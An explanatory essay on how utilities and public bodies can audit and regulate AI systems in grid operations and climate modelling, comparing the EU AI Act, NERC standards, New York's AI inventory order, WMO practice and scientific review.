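An inventory does not show what a system did on a particular night. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, Wilden (2026) quotes an expert who believes most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". This is one person's judgement, not a survey result. Wilden also reports that utilities are holding back from using AI more widely because some of its output is uneven or impossible to audit.

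Suppose a transmission line overheats at 3 a.m. after an operator followed a program's advice. An investigator would need to know:

1. which readings the program received, and when
2. which version of the model was running
3. what the program recommended
4. what the operator saw and did
5. which commands reached the switches

The investigator needs the sensor readings to tell a bad sensor from a bad model, and the model version to repeat the calculation. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, an engineer can run it again on the stored readings. A language-model agent may take different steps the second time, so the utility has to record each step as it happens. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier may also have replaced it since.

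The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and the organisation that uses the system must normally keep the logs for at least six months. The Act does not require this for forecasting tools and other systems outside the high-risk category, even though utilities use many of them. NERC's security standards require logs of events such as failed logins, which help trace an intruder but do not record why a model recommended opening a switch. New York could close part of this gap by asking each utility to reconstruct one past recommendation from its records.

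### What governs public climate and weather models

Nobody needs a licence to publish a climate emulator. If an EU government uses one to plan flood defences, the Floods Directive requires it to review its plans every six years and consider the likely effects of climate change. The directive does not specify which climate model to use or how to test it, so the model's quality depends mainly on scientific practice.

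Open code and data let other scientists look for faults. Zhang could test ACE2, cBottle and NeuralGCM with a warmer ocean because the developers had released these models. To repeat such a test, a scientist needs the trained weights as well as the code. To judge whether the test is fair, the scientist also needs to know what data the developers trained the model on and how they chose the final version.

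Peer reviewers can find weak arguments and ask for more tests, but they rarely run the model themselves. The IPCC's reports go through a broader review, in which outside experts, governments or both comment on several drafts. The IPCC later publishes the comments and the replies. Neither form of review can stop a city from using an unreviewed model.

In intercomparison projects, such as AIMIP for learned atmosphere models, every group has to run the same experiment, which reveals errors a developer might not look for or report. But participation is voluntary, so a developer with a poor model can stay away. The organisers also choose what to test, and AIMIP's first phase left out carbon dioxide.

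The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather, climate and water, coordinates national weather services. Its technical regulations include standard practices that member countries are expected to follow, and a country that cannot follow one should tell WMO why. Under its 2021 data policy, members exchange core weather data free of charge. WMO also sets common methods for verifying global forecasts, which weather services can apply to both learned and physical models.

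WMO's work on AI has included pilot projects, such as one on nowcasting (forecasting the next few hours). WMO's regulations apply to countries, so it cannot order a company such as Google to change a forecast that the company sends straight to the public. It also cannot fine a weather service for adopting a learned model without enough testing.

### What each approach can detect, compel and punish

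| Approach | Can detect | Can compel | Can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Missing tests, logs or oversight in high-risk systems | Corrections, or withdrawal from the market | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for most companies |
| NERC standards | Security gaps and breaches of operating rules on the main grid | Corrections within a set time | Fines above $1 million a day for each violation |
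| New York's order | Which AI systems utilities use, and under what policies | Regular reports, and possibly new rules later | Penalties for disobeying an order |
| Connecticut's petition | Nothing until the regulator acts | Nothing | Nothing |
| Scientific governance | Errors in models that others can run or compare | Nothing directly | Rejected papers and lost trust |

The EU has the strongest powers over individual AI products, but only over a narrow category of them. New York will learn about far more systems, though in less depth. An early inventory would also help European regulators, because providers initially decide for themselves whether their systems are high-risk, and a mistake may go unnoticed until something fails.

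Industry objected to the EU timetable mainly because companies would have to comply before the standards were ready. The postponement largely resolves this, but it adds a problem for the public by giving suppliers a reason to install high-risk systems early. A private company that installs one before December 2027 may keep it outside the new duties for as long as its design stays much the same.

New York's utilities have responded cautiously, without open opposition. National Grid told WXXI News that it would provide the inventory and that it already has policies to protect customers' data. Utilities could reasonably object to publishing every detail, since a list of the AI systems in a control room would help an attacker. The commission could meet that objection by keeping technical details confidential and publishing a summary.

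Coleman, a consumer advocate, accepts that AI could lower customers' costs, but told WSHU that savings cannot come at the expense of safety, reliability or consumer protection. A state commission can act on this concern because it controls retail prices. If a utility cannot show that a tool works, the commission can refuse to let it charge customers for the tool, without having to prove that the software is unsafe.

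None of these regulators would routinely check a climate emulator used to set the height of a flood wall. The public authority paying for the wall could check it through its contract. It could require the developer to hand over the code and weights. It could also pay an independent team to test the emulator in a warmer climate, and compare the proposed height with the results of several physical models before construction begins.
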